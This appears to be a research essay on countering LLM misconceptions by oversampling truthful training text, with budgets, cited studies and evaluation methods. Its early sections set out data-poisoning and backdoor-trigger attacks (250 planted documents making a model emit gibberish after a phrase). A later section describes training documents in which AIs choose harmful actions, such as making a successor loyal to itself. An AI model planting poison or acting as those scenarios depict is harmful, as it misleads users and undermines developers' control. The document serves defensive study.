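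In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) ran a test closer to the subject of common misconceptions. They trained models of 600 million to 7 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% was planted text. Some of this text favored one company's products over a competitor's, and some made simple false comparisons, such as that Mont Blanc is taller than Mount Everest. There were 50 comparisons of each kind. The researchers then gave the models ordinary post-training on helpful and harmless answers.

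After all this, models trained on the planted text were still more likely than models trained without it to give answers favoring the planted side. This was true for both products and facts, and on questions that had not appeared in training. One 7-billion-parameter model answered that Texas is smaller than California and gave invented areas for both. The prompts needed no special phrase, so anyone who asked could have received these answers.

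However, 0.1% comes to 100 million tokens, or about a million per comparison if the researchers divided them evenly over 100 comparisons, which is not a small dose for a single fact. Most of the false statements probably also had few texts directly contradicting them. For example, many texts give the height of Everest, but few compare it with Mont Blanc. Graf and colleagues later found a smaller shift in company preferences at 0.001%, but Zhang and colleagues tested doses that low only for an attack that used a trigger.

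### Why 250 documents were enough for a trigger

The strongest evidence for an absolute number comes from Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and planted 100, 250 or 500 documents in each training corpus to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and write normally otherwise. At the usual ratio of about 20 training tokens per parameter, the corpus grew from 12 billion tokens for the smallest models to 260 billion for the largest. Some of the smaller models were trained on half or twice the usual amount.

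The attack failed with 100 planted documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The effect also appeared at about the same point in training, once the models had trained on a similar number of planted documents.

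In a second set of tests, on a 6.9-billion-parameter model, the planted examples taught the model to switch from English to German instead of producing gibberish. The researchers varied the planted fraction from 0.1% to 5%, and again the total number of planted examples mattered far more than the percentage. Fine-tuning experiments produced the same result. Anthropic, which helped run the study, argues that percentages are an unrealistic way to measure such attacks, because a fixed percentage of a growing corpus soon amounts to more text than an attacker could plant.

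It is tempting to conclude that 250 truthful documents would correct any misconception. But a rare trigger, unlike a misconception, has almost no competing text. In the terms of the formula, $F=250$ and $T=0$, and the false share is

$$\frac{250}{250+0}=100\%$$

however many trillions of tokens surround it. A constant number of documents is what we should expect when nothing contradicts them. The experiments measure how many exposures a model needs to learn an uncontested pattern, and they leave open how many it needs to overcome thousands of texts that assert the opposite.

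This makes them more useful for data voids than for popular falsehoods. In the earlier example of a rumour about a laboratory, only 1,140 truthful exposures were needed for a false share of 5%, and it was unclear whether a model would learn anything from so few. The trigger results suggest it might, because a few hundred exposures can teach a model something simple. But a fact about a laboratory can be worded in many ways, and the model has to use it to answer many different questions, so it is surely harder to learn than the rule that a certain phrase is followed by gibberish.

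### Does unrelated text dilute a falsehood?

According to the formula, a larger or cleaner corpus won't offset false claims, because text that takes no side on a claim drops out of the calculation. The results of Souly and colleagues are consistent with this, since twenty times as much clean text did not weaken the trigger. A billion extra tokens of good chemistry text will probably not make a model less likely to say that the flag on the Moon was waving in a wind.

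Training on unrelated text can still weaken what a model learned earlier. When Souly and colleagues continued training on clean text alone, the switch to German slowly became less reliable. The speed of this decline depended on how they had mixed the planted text into the earlier training, but with only three mixtures to compare, they drew no conclusion about why. The effect of truthful text should weaken in the same way, which is a reason not to count an exposure near the start of training as equal to one near the end.

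A model may also learn almost no facts from a source that makes up too small a share of its corpus. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025), Gu, Lyu and colleagues mixed synthetic biographies into ordinary web text. Below a certain share, the models memorised almost none of the biographies even with long training, but above it they quickly memorised more and more. Gu and colleagues suggest this happens because a model has limited capacity and lowers its average loss most by using it on text that comes up often.

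This appears to contradict the trigger experiments because the tasks were very different. One rule about one phrase takes up almost no capacity, while thousands of biographies, each with its own dates and places, take up a lot. A list of corrections for common misconceptions falls in between. It contains perhaps a thousand facts, many of which already appear in the model's training data, so competition for capacity is unlikely to be the main obstacle in a large model. It could well be an obstacle in a small model or for a long list of obscure claims.

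### How often a model has to see a fact

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues studied how the number of relevant training documents affects accuracy on ordinary trivia in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2023). For each question, they counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject of the question and its answer. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around ten such documents and more than 55% when there were around 10,000. When they retrained a smaller model without the relevant documents for some questions, its accuracy on those questions fell, which shows that the documents were partly responsible for the accuracy.

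These counts overestimate exposures to the fact, because a document can mention a person and a city without saying that the person was born there. The results also come from old models. Still, they show that accuracy improved gradually, with no sudden jump at any number of documents, and that a thousandfold increase in documents only slightly more than doubled it.

Allen-Zhu and Li measured how much factual knowledge language models store in *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.3* (2024). Their models stored about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter after 1,000 exposures to each synthetic fact, and about half as much after 100. Allen-Zhu and Li then filled seven-eighths of the training tokens with other biographies that the models had little chance to learn. This cut the capacity for the useful facts by a factor of about twenty at 100 exposures, but the loss was much smaller at 1,000.

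These results suggest aiming for at least several hundred exposures to a rare fact, and preferably a thousand or more. That is the minimum for learning the fact at all. If false text on the subject is common, meeting the ratio will take far more exposures, so developers should calculate both numbers and use the larger. The two are about equal for the laboratory rumour, but the ratio gives a much larger number for a claim with 6,000 false passages.

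### How often a text can be repeated

An exposure can be a new passage or another pass over an old one. Repetition is easier, but it becomes less useful each time.

In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues trained models of up to 9 billion parameters on datasets that they repeated for different numbers of passes. Up to about four passes, repeated text was almost as good as new text. Beyond that, its value declined, and eventually further passes added practically nothing. Their fitted curve implies that $n$ passes over a dataset are worth about

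$$1+15.4\left(1-e^{-(n-1)/15.4}\right)$$

passes of entirely new text. Four passes are worth about 3.7, while 28.5 passes are worth only about 13.8. No number of passes is worth more than 16.4.

Suppose this curve also held for passages about one claim. Repeating the 4,000 truthful passages 28.5 times would then count as about 55,000 exposures, not 114,000, and the false share would be about 10% instead of 5%. Even endless repetition could not bring the false share below 8%. To reach 5%, developers would have to find or write new passages.

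Muennighoff and colleagues repeated the whole dataset and measured the model's average loss, whereas oversampling repeats a small part of the data to change the model's answers on one subject. Hernandez, Brown and colleagues ran an experiment closer to oversampling in *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data* (2022), repeating a small part of the data many times and leaving the rest unique. When they repeated 0.1% of the data 100 times, so that it made up 10% of the training tokens, a model with 800 million parameters performed only about as well as one half its size. They suspected that memorising the repeated text word for word was using up the model's capacity.

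The damage was greatest at intermediate amounts of repetition, where the model could just about memorise the text but doing so used much of its capacity. A few passes over text that makes up 1% of the tokens should be much safer, although Hernandez and colleagues tested only models that are small by current standards.

Later work supports somewhat more repetition when the text is good. Fang, Pouransari and colleagues, in *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (2025), found that up to ten passes over heavily filtered data could beat a single pass over a collection ten times as large if they adjusted the training settings. Olmo 3's limit of seven passes for its best pages falls in the same range. Fewer passes are safe for claims that contradict what a model has learned, since repetition did harm when Slocum and colleagues planted a highly implausible one. Four passes is therefore a cautious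 planning figure, and seven to ten might be acceptable for easy claims.

### A budget for one claim and for a thousand

The number of truthful exposures needed to reach a given false share $q$ follows from the formula:

$$wT=F\cdot\frac{1-q}{q}$$

For $q=5\%$ this is $19F$. The number of existing truthful passages affects how many more developers have to find or write, but not the total. With 6,000 false passages, the total is 114,000 exposures, the same as giving 4,000 passages a weight of 28.5. If each passage stays useful for four passes, that takes 28,500 distinct passages, of which 24,500 would be new. At 500 tokens per exposure, the model trains on 57 million tokens about this one claim.

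| Target false share | Truthful exposures | Distinct passages | Tokens per claim | Tokens for 1,000 claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 24,000 | 6,000 | 12 million | 12 billion |
| 10% | 54,000 | 13,500 | 27 million | 27 billion |
| 5% | 114,000 | 28,500 | 57 million | 57 billion |
| 1% | 594,000 | 148,500 | 297 million | 297 billion |

A thousand such claims at a target of 5% would take 57 billion tokens, or just under 1% of a 6-trillion-token corpus. That is a lot of text on a thousand subjects, but it isn't absurd, since Slocum and colleagues generated 40,000 documents to plant a single fact. Getting from 5% to 1% would take five times as much text, and it is hard to see the benefit when the formula is only approximate.

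The budget depends on the target and on the count of 6,000 false passages per claim, and any error in that count changes the budget in proportion. It also assumes that all 1,000 claims are equally common. In reality, a few falsehoods are very common and most are fairly rare, so a realistic list could need much less text. If the average claim had 600 false passages, 5.7 billion tokens would be enough.

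The figure of 500 tokens is probably too high for much of the text. The formula counts passages, and a forum post of 100 tokens can take a side as clearly as an article can. In the earlier example, 5,000 of the false passages were forum posts and 1,000 were neutral reference text. Reaching 5% in each register takes 95,000 exposures to truthful forum posts and 19,000 to neutral passages. If the posts average 100 tokens and the neutral passages 500, the total is 19 million tokens, a third of the original estimate. (This assumes that a short passage teaches a model as much as a long one, which may be too generous.)

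The limit of four passes is also uncertain, but it affects only how many distinct passages developers need. If they could train on each passage eight times instead of four, they would need half as many passages for the same number of training tokens.

The weakest assumption is that a model's false output matches the weighted share of false text. The results of Churina and colleagues fit this assumption on average, but their models knew the truth beforehand and were trained on nothing else. The formula also describes output at a temperature of 1 and doesn't account for post-training. At a temperature of 0.25, if the choice depends on a single token, a false share of 32% in the training text would bring false output down to 5%. That takes about 12,500 exposures (roughly 6 million tokens) instead of 114,000. But a model that had firmly learned a falsehood in earlier training could need more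 truthful text than the formula predicts. Because temperature alone makes the estimate uncertain by a factor of about nine, it would be sensible to test two or three amounts of text on a few real claims before writing 24,500 passages about each of a thousand.

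## When in training to add the text, and what it costs

The budgets for truthful text count every exposure as equal, whenever it comes. In practice, developers can add the text throughout pretraining, only in mid-training, in continued pretraining of a finished model, or in fine-tuning, and the price differs enormously. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained models of 6.9 billion parameters at about 20,000 hours of computing on H100 chips per full run. If cost rises in proportion to the number of tokens, their stages compare like this:

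| Where the text enters | Tokens in the stage | H100-hours (rough) | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throughout pretraining | 550 billion | 20,000 | The developer of a new model |
| Mid-training only | 50 billion | 1,800 | The developer, or anyone with a copy saved just before the stage |
| Continued pretraining | 1 billion | 36 | Anyone with the model's weights |
| Fine-tuning | 4 billion | 150 | Anyone with the weights, and customers of some closed models |

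The fine-tuning row covers two passes through a complete set of 2.15 million conversations. Adding a few thousand questions about misconceptions would take almost no extra compute. Mistakes are also easier to fix when the text is added late in training. If a verdict changes, as it did for the origin of COVID-19, a developer can repeat a short final stage without repeating pretraining, which would hardly be practical.

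Late stages, however, have little room for added text. According to *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), that model's first stage used 6.4 trillion tokens, its second 1.4 trillion, and the remaining stages together 0.36 trillion, about 4% of the total. The 57 billion tokens estimated earlier for a thousand common falsehoods would take up more than half of Olmo 3's mid-training. A developer who wants to add all the text late needs a shorter list of falsehoods, or evidence that a late exposure has more effect than an early one.

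### Extra weight for trusted sources

Developers have given trusted sources extra weight for years. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) reports that Wikipedia made up about 0.6% of the tokens collected for OpenAI's GPT-3 but 3% of those used in training, about five times its original share. Training covered Wikipedia 3.4 times but less than half of the main web crawl. The Pile, an open collection from the same year, included Wikipedia three times, which doubled its share to 1.5%.

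Papers on newer open models describe their training mixtures in similar detail. *Apertus* (2025) lists 33 billion tokens of cleaned Wikipedia, and *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) gives the number of passes over each source in each of three phases. The research models in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) were trained on a mixture that was 6.0% Wikipedia and 11.9% Reddit. *Gaperon* (2025) describes a family of English and French models whose later mixtures replace some web text with educational code, mathematics and synthetic text.

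All these developers aimed for general quality. Apertus's developers compared mixtures for the final phase by their combined benchmark scores. *Repetition Mismatch* (2026) selects the shares of Wikipedia text and medical papers by how well a model predicts other text from those sources. A model could do well on that measure and still continue a forum post with a conspiracy theory.

So these weights don't show whether oversampling reduces falsehoods. GPT-3 repeated many misconceptions on TruthfulQA despite its fivefold weight on Wikipedia, but it might have done worse without that weight, and nobody trained such a version for comparison.

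### How facts fade

In Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, the authors resumed the pretraining of partly trained OLMo models and inserted passages about invented subjects, such as a government of Mars. After each exposure, the probability of the right completion jumped, and then it sank again as ordinary training continued. If $R(t)$ is the fraction of the gain that remains after $t$ further steps, then roughly

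$$R(t_2)-R(t_1)\approx -a\log\frac{t_2}{t_1}$$

so each doubling of the time since the last exposure removes about the same amount. The constant $a$ was between 0.14 and 0.26 in the 7-billion-parameter model.

Chang and colleagues infer that a model learns a fact only if the next exposure comes before the gain from the previous one has disappeared. That would explain why models fail to learn rare facts no matter how long they train. It also suggests spreading truthful passages through training instead of bunching them, especially in a data void.

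Models that had already trained on 1.5 trillion tokens gained no more from an exposure than models that had trained on 170 billion. The only advantage of adding text late therefore seems to be that its effect has less time to fade. Cutting the batch size (the amount of text used for each parameter update) to a sixteenth made the immediate effect of each exposure larger, but the effect faded much faster. This is a problem for small groups doing continued pretraining on a few chips, because they usually have to use small batches.

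The timing within mid-training may matter less than expected. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) reran the 50-billion-token mid-training of OLMo 2 1B with 7,814 documents inserted in place of existing passages. They compared the result with the released model, which had otherwise seen the same data. Tokens in unfamiliar documents seen once ended up with probabilities about 2% higher, on average, than tokens in similar documents that were left out.

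Documents inserted in the first 4,000 of nearly 24,000 training steps kept at most 21% of their peak effect, while those inserted after step 20,000 kept 82%. But the early documents' peak effect was about four times as large (0.084 against 0.022 in log-probability per token), because the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, fell steadily to zero. Multiplying peak by retention gives about 0.018 in both cases. With a different learning-rate schedule, the higher early peak might not offset the lower retention.

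Banaei and colleagues also found that the effect grew almost in proportion to the number of copies, up to 32, and that 89% of the average single-exposure effect survived full post-training. These results are encouraging, but they measure how well the model predicts a document's own words. A model can become better at predicting a fact-check without changing its answer to a question. The researchers couldn't afford to rerun pretraining, so they didn't compare an exposure there with one in mid-training.

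A model may still store a fact it has stopped recalling. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) describes models that stopped recalling old facts when they started training on new ones, then recovered many of them as training on the same new facts continued. The new data did not repeat the old facts, so the models must have retained the ones they recovered. A model could also retain a falsehood that it seems to have forgotten.

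Adding corrections one at a time is probably a poor way to keep a model current. In *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026), researchers taught a 4-billion-parameter model twenty facts one after another. Varied examples improved retention a good deal, but strict accuracy on questions about the earlier facts still ended below 50%. A developer who updates a model after every new rumour should include the old corrections in each update.

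### Documents about well-behaved AI

*Alignment Pretraining* compares training stages directly, although it concerns behaviour. Tice and colleagues tested whether a model acts more like the AI systems described in its training data. They had language models write millions of documents in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice, such as whether to make its successor loyal to its developers or to itself. The AI chooses well in one set of documents and badly in the other. They then trained otherwise similar models from scratch, with one set or the other making up about 1% of the data, and asked each model to choose between two actions in 4,174 scenarios.

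The ordinary model chose the harmful action 45% of the time on questions whose scenarios the documents covered. Good examples cut this to 9%, and bad examples raised it to 51%. On questions with no matching documents, good examples cut the rate from 40% to 6%, while bad examples made no difference. The effect of good examples lasted through post-training on ordinary chat and safety data. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on good examples chose the harmful action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model.

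The researchers trained another model on data with most discussion of AI filtered out. It chose the harmful action 31% of the time on the covered questions, so adding good text worked much better than removing bad text. Levy and colleagues' first two proposals present a similar choice, and this result favors oversampling.

Adding the documents late in training worked nearly as well as adding them throughout, and used about 500 million tokens of good examples, a tenth as many. Before post-training, late insertion had the larger effect. After post-training, the rate was 13.2% for the model trained on good examples throughout and 15.2% for the one trained on them only in continued pretraining. Tice and colleagues trained one model per condition, so the two-point gap could easily be chance.

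I would not assume that a tenth of the text is enough for factual corrections too. The ordinary model chose the harmful action 45% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance, which suggests that it had no firm tendency to overcome. A popular misconception may be much more firmly established. The documents also all taught much the same lesson, that an AI chooses the safe action, and the model could apply it to new scenarios. Learning about the rod in the Moon flag doesn't help a model answer a question about the Van Allen belts. A factual correction, unlike a tendency to behave well, may also be contradicted by thousands of other passages. The study is good evidence that late text can have a lasting effect, but it doesn't show how much late text is needed to correct a false belief.

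### Fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts

Fine-tuning is the easiest stage for most people to use, and Joshi and colleagues showed on TruthfulQA that it can change a model's answers about misconceptions. It is less suitable for teaching a model new facts. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), Gekhman and colleagues varied how many of the fine-tuning examples contained new facts. The model learned those examples more slowly than familiar ones, and as it learned them, it gave more wrong answers to other questions. They concluded that models get most of their facts from pretraining and that fine-tuning mainly teaches them to use those facts.

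In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) reproduced the effect and looked for its cause. They fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 8,000 questions it could already answer and 8,000 it could not, then tested it on other facts it could recall before fine-tuning.

| Fine-tuning | New facts learned | Other known facts still correct |
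|---|---|---|
| Familiar facts only | none included | 95.8% |
| Familiar and new facts | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| The same, changing only the attention layers | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| The same, with self-distillation | over 93% | about 91% |

Training only the attention layers, which pass information between tokens, taught the model the question format but not the new facts. Self-distillation, which penalizes the model when its probabilities move away from those of a saved copy, almost removed the side effect here. But if the saved copy produces a falsehood, the penalty pushes the model back toward it, so developers may want to exclude the corrected claims from the penalty.

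The damage seems to come from new facts resembling old ones. When the model learned that Bergadena, an invented city, is in Greece, it began making mistakes about real cities such as Milan. It forgot almost nothing when the new subjects had random codes for names, even after a million new facts. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites related work in which newly learned answers became more probable even in irrelevant contexts.

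This may be a small problem for popular misconceptions, because a large model's training data usually includes the true account already, and familiar facts did no harm. Corrections to claims in a data void, however, are new to the model, and they often involve places and people that resemble others in its training data. It is better to add these corrections in pretraining or mid-training, mixed with plenty of other text.

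### Losses on unrelated questions

Training on a narrow set of true texts can weaken a model's other abilities, as it did for the control model of Churina and colleagues. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, measured this with pairs of models that differed only in whether the added statements were true. Both pairs started from the 9-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5-9B-Base. In one pair, the texts gave Spain's capital as either Madrid or Beijing. In the other, they put the spleen on either the left or the right side of the body. These are the scores on the 14,042 questions of MMLU:

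| Subject of the added text | Original model | After true text | After false text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of Spain | 77.35% | 73.28% | 72.97% |
| Position of the spleen | 77.35% | 69.56% | 69.35% |

The model trained on false text about the capital scored 4.39 points lower than the original model. Training on true text lowered the score by about 4.1 points, and the difference of 0.31 is too small to distinguish from zero. For the spleen, the score fell by about 7.8 points with true text and 8.0 with false text. Someone who compared the false-text model only with the original would blame the falsehood for damage that the narrow training caused.

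The exact sizes are uncertain. When Tian and Rizoiu repeated the capital experiment with different random seeds, one of the truthful models fell to 61.1%. Some of the loss may also reflect how the models answered the questions. After training on true text about the capital, the model chose option D on 41% of questions, up from 24%. With five worked examples in the prompt, the truthful model scored slightly higher than the original (73.2% against 72.1%), so it had evidently not lost 4% of its knowledge.

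Other side effects are easier to see in conversation. After continued pretraining on true statements about capitals, a Llama chat model answered all twelve direct questions correctly. But when Tian and Rizoiu asked it to choose between options A and B, it repeated a passage of its training text on all 768 prompts. A Gemma model did something similar on 271. Neither model had failed this way before the training, which showed both of them the same 80 background documents over and over. When a finished chat model goes through continued pretraining, no later stage repairs the damage to its chat behavior, so it is probably safer to train the base model and then repeat post-training.

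Newman and colleagues found that models can also become evasive after fine-tuning on answers filtered for accuracy. A model trained mostly on rebuttals could similarly start correcting users who have said nothing wrong.

### Mixing in general text

The usual protection is to mix the new text with general text, often by replaying some of the earlier training data. Training then counteracts parameter changes that help with the corrections but increase the loss on general text. Full pretraining includes this mix automatically, because truthful text on the chosen claims is at most a percent or so of the data.

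Replay doesn't fully prevent the drop in benchmark scores. Tice and colleagues used replayed text for half of the tokens in continued pretraining, but the average score on seven benchmarks still fell from 49% to 47% after post-training, and MMLU fell from 53% to 47%. When they added good examples throughout pretraining instead, MMLU fell only to 51%, but the average fell to 45%. They ran each condition only once, so it is hard to say how much of this was chance.

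A little general text is not enough either. The spleen experiment included 1,200 general documents alongside 1,800 about the spleen, and the model still lost nearly 8 points. In separate runs, Tian and Rizoiu alternated the false text with ordinary instructions and answers. The capital model then scored 70.5%, lower than without the instructions, and the spleen model scored 71.5%, higher than without them. None of these experiments varied only the proportion of general text, so there is no tested ratio to recommend.

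The general text should at least be fresh and varied. When Tian and Rizoiu replaced the repeated documents with new background text, the Llama and Gemma models became better at predicting unseen text. But the models that had learned false capitals still stated nearly all of them.

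## Measuring whether false output has fallen

To find out whether added truthful text reduced a model's false output, developers have to compare the model with another model that never saw that text. The model's own earlier version is not a suitable comparison, because Tian and Rizoiu found that training on a narrow set of texts changed a model's scores whether the texts were true or false.

### The models and the claims

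The matched control should be trained in the same way on the same number of tokens, but with accurate text about other subjects in place of the corrections. That text should have the same mix of registers and the same amount of repetition. Without this control, developers can't tell whether an improvement came from the corrections or from better prose. Developers who can afford it should also train each version several times with different random seeds, because two runs on the same data can differ a lot.

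Before writing the added text, the developers should choose at random which claims it will correct. Otherwise they will tend to choose claims that already have the most accurate text written about them, which the model may already answer well. They should leave out some whole topics and some claims within the topics they cover. For example, the text might explain why the flag on the Moon seemed to wave but not why the photographs show no stars. If false output fell only on the corrected claims, that would suggest that the model learned those corrections. If it fell equally everywhere, the model might have learned to write as truthful sources do, or it might just have started denying more of what people ask about.

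The test therefore needs true claims that sound false. For example, the US Public Health Service left hundreds of Black men with syphilis untreated for decades to study the disease, and the CIA gave people LSD without their knowledge. *CONSPIRED* (Bates, Glockner and colleagues, 2025) mentions Watergate and National Security Agency surveillance as conspiracy theories that later proved accurate. A model trained on thousands of rebuttals could learn that stories of secret government wrongdoing are generally false. If it affirmed fewer false conspiracy theories but denied more documented conspiracies, it would have become more dismissive rather than more truthful. About half of the questions should concern true claims, so that always answering "no" would be right only half the time.

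### The questions

The wording of a question can change the result more than most changes to the training data would. The Decoder's *ChatGPT and Gemini voice bots are easy to trick into spreading falsehoods* describes a test in which NewsGuard put 20 false claims to voice assistants in three ways. After neutral questions, ChatGPT and Gemini each repeated one of the 20 claims (5%). After questions that assumed the claim was true, the rates were 10% for ChatGPT and 20% for Gemini. When NewsGuard asked for a radio script containing the falsehood, they rose to 50% and 45%. The overall rates were nearly equal, at 22% for ChatGPT and 23% for Gemini, but without the script requests they would have been 7.5% and 12.5%.

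Developers should report results separately for each kind of prompt. They should judge oversampling mainly by the results on neutral and leading prompts, since it isn't meant to stop a model from following an instruction to mislead.

Each claim also needs to appear in several registers, for example as a plain question, a forum post to continue and a request for a school essay. It needs to appear in several languages too, including some in which the developers added no text. In *AI Misinformation Monitor*, a NewsGuard audit of ten chatbots in seven languages, Sadeghi, Labbe and colleagues (2025) found failure rates of over 50% in Russian and Chinese, higher than in English. They counted non-answers as failures, so false output does not account for all of that difference.

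One answer per question is not enough to show whether a model's false output has fallen. TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu* reports that the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked five chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. When asked when England last won a major football trophy, several gave the right year, 2025, on some days and 2022 on others. Product updates could explain part of this, but a model's answers also vary when its weights are fixed, unless the temperature is zero. Developers should collect several answers to each question at the temperature that users will get.

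### The judges

Someone then has to shuffle both models' answers and remove anything that identifies their source. A judge who knows which model was trained on extra truthful text, and hopes that it worked, may read its ambiguous answers generously. Judges decide whether each answer affirms the claim, rejects it or takes no side, and mentioning a theory doesn't count as affirming it.

Some answers mix accurate and false statements. In NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), reporters asked Meta AI whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers who had received medical treatment in France had stayed there illegally. It attributed the claim to the French magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it, and noted the lack of official confirmation only in the sixth paragraph. NPR checked whether each answer's opening was accurate or challenged a false premise, whether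 its body correctly analysed the claim or its sourcing at any point, and whether it reached the right conclusion. An answer that met all three criteria counted as a debunk, one that met none as a complete failure, and any other as "muddled". NewsGuard's *AI False Claims Monitor* counts an answer as misinformation if it repeats a false claim "only with a caveat urging caution".

Either rule can work if the developers fix it in advance, but the choice strongly affects the rate. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) covers a study of seven chatbots and AI search tools before the US midterm elections. Clear factual errors appeared in 5.1% of answers, and the figure rose to 10.9% when the researchers included misleading claims. Publishing the number of mixed answers separately is safer than counting them as either true or false.

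### Four measures that can disagree

The cheapest measure compares the probabilities that a model gives to a true and a false answer to the same question $x$:

$$\Delta=\log p(\text{true answer}\mid x)-\log p(\text{false answer}\mid x)$$

Comparing the probabilities that a model assigns to a true and a false wording requires no judges, works on a model that has had no post-training, and can detect changes too small to show up in a few sampled answers. But the comparison covers only the two wordings that the tester chose, and it favors the shorter one. Like other pairwise scores, it is also misleading when a wrong answer can take many forms.

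Multiple choice is also easy to score, but it gives the model the true answer to recognise, which a user's question usually doesn't. Models can also develop a bias toward one letter, as Tian and Rizoiu's model did with option D, so testers should rotate the options.

Free generation is closest to ordinary use. Judges, or software that people have checked, split each answer into separate claims and mark each one. The results depend on whether testers count false claims or answers that contain at least one. If 2% of claims are false and each answer makes 20 independent claims, about a third of the answers contain an error. This may partly explain why AFP's *Spewing US election falsehoods, AI chatbots face scrutiny* reports an error in almost 40% of election answers in a study by the start-up Forum AI, while the midterm study above found clear errors in 5.1%. The two studies also used different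 questions and models. To evaluate oversampling, testers should mainly count answers that affirm the listed claim, and count other errors separately.

Finally, testers can challenge both models' answers over several turns, using the same script of objections. AFP reports that the Brennan Center for Justice, a nonpartisan policy institute, found that leading chatbots rejected common election conspiracy theories even after repeated challenges. Testers should also challenge correct answers about true claims, because a model that never changes its answer isn't necessarily accurate.

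Suppose the question is why the flag on the Moon looks as if it is waving. The tester's true answer is "A rod holds it out", and the false one is "The wind is blowing". With invented numbers, the measures could come out like this:

| Measure | Control | Model with truthful text |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the listed true answer | 10% | 40% |
| Probability of the listed false answer | 20% | 5% |
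| Probability of all other false answers | 20% | 35% |
| Log-probability difference | −0.7 | +2.1 |
| Choice between the two listed answers | False | True |
| Free answers that affirm the falsehood | 40% | 40% |
| The same after two objections from the user | 45% | 60% |

The truthful text taught the model one sentence and made one false answer rare, but the model now gives other false answers more often, such as that a draught in the studio moved the cloth. The first two measures show a clear success, the third no change and the last a setback, because the model learned no explanation that would help it answer an objection. In a case like this, the free answers should decide whether false output has fallen. (None of the four measures tests what a model does with a fact in later decisions, which needs separate tasks.)

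### How many answers a test needs

Suppose the control affirms false claims in 10% of its answers and the developers want to detect a fall to 5%. They want an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real (80% power) and accept a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is no difference. With $p_1=0.10$, $p_2=0.05$ and $\bar p$ as their average, each model must supply

$$n=\frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)}+0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2}\approx 435$$

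independent answers. At those rates, about 44 answers from the control and 22 from the other model would be false. Levy and colleagues had only 340 answers per setting in their study of GPT-2.

Tests must be far larger when false answers are rarer. Detecting a fall from 2% to 1% takes about 2,300 answers per model. Such low rates may be more realistic for well-known misconceptions, since Full Fact's ten-week study found that chatbots usually resisted entrenched falsehoods, according to TRT Haber.

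These numbers assume that each answer is independent, but twenty answers about the Moon flag tend to be right or wrong together. If a test has $m$ answers per claim and the correlation between them is $\rho$, the required number grows by a factor of

$$1+(m-1)\rho$$

With twenty answers per claim and an illustrative correlation of 0.3, the factor is 6.7, so each model needs about 2,900 answers, spread over 146 claims. Drawing more answers per claim barely reduces the number of claims needed, which would still be about 130 with unlimited answers per claim. Answers can also cluster by topic, which raises the requirement further.

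Giving both models the same questions and comparing them claim by claim recovers some of this loss, because differences in difficulty between claims partly cancel. A large enough test can establish that the two models differ, but if each version was trained only once, the difference could still come from the random seed.

### TruthfulQA today

TruthfulQA is the obvious starting point, because Lin and colleagues designed it to test whether models repeat falsehoods learned from human text. Its questions span 38 categories, including health, law, finance and politics. The best model they tested in 2021 was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for humans.

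Researchers still use the benchmark, but it has several weaknesses besides how often "no" is the right answer. A model can score well by declining to answer, because the test measures whether the model avoids stating falsehoods. In early 2025, Alex Turner and Mark Kurzeja showed that a few simple rules were enough to answer about 80% of the original multiple-choice questions correctly without reading the questions themselves. The benchmark's creators replaced that version with one that has two options per question.

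The questions have also been public for five years, so a current model may have trained on them and their answers. A matched control would have trained on the same leaked text, which keeps the comparison fair but leaves less room for improvement. A greater danger is that a developer's own truthful text covers the test questions almost word for word, since both draw on the same popular misconceptions.

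The benchmark also has only about 21 questions per category, too few to measure a change on one topic. It now works best as a secondary check, with free-form answers and true claims added.

### What ConspirED measures

*CONSPIRED* tests how models handle conspiratorial reasoning. Bates and colleagues collected 1,974 excerpts from conspiracy articles and labelled each with traits such as extreme suspicion of official accounts or treating counter-evidence as part of the plot. They then paired each of 50 claims that fact-checkers had refuted with an excerpt on a similar subject, and asked six models to rewrite every text "to sound more journalistic".

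On average, the models complied without resistance for 40.3% of the conspiracy excerpts but only 19.7% of the fact-checked claims. The difference varied a lot between models. DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4 both refused 48% of the fact-checked claims, but DeepSeek-R1 refused 2% of the excerpts and Claude Sonnet 4 refused 44%. Even when the models hedged, they often presented the conspiratorial reasoning as one side of a legitimate debate. Bates and colleagues conclude that the models recognise particular false claims rather than the reasoning behind them.

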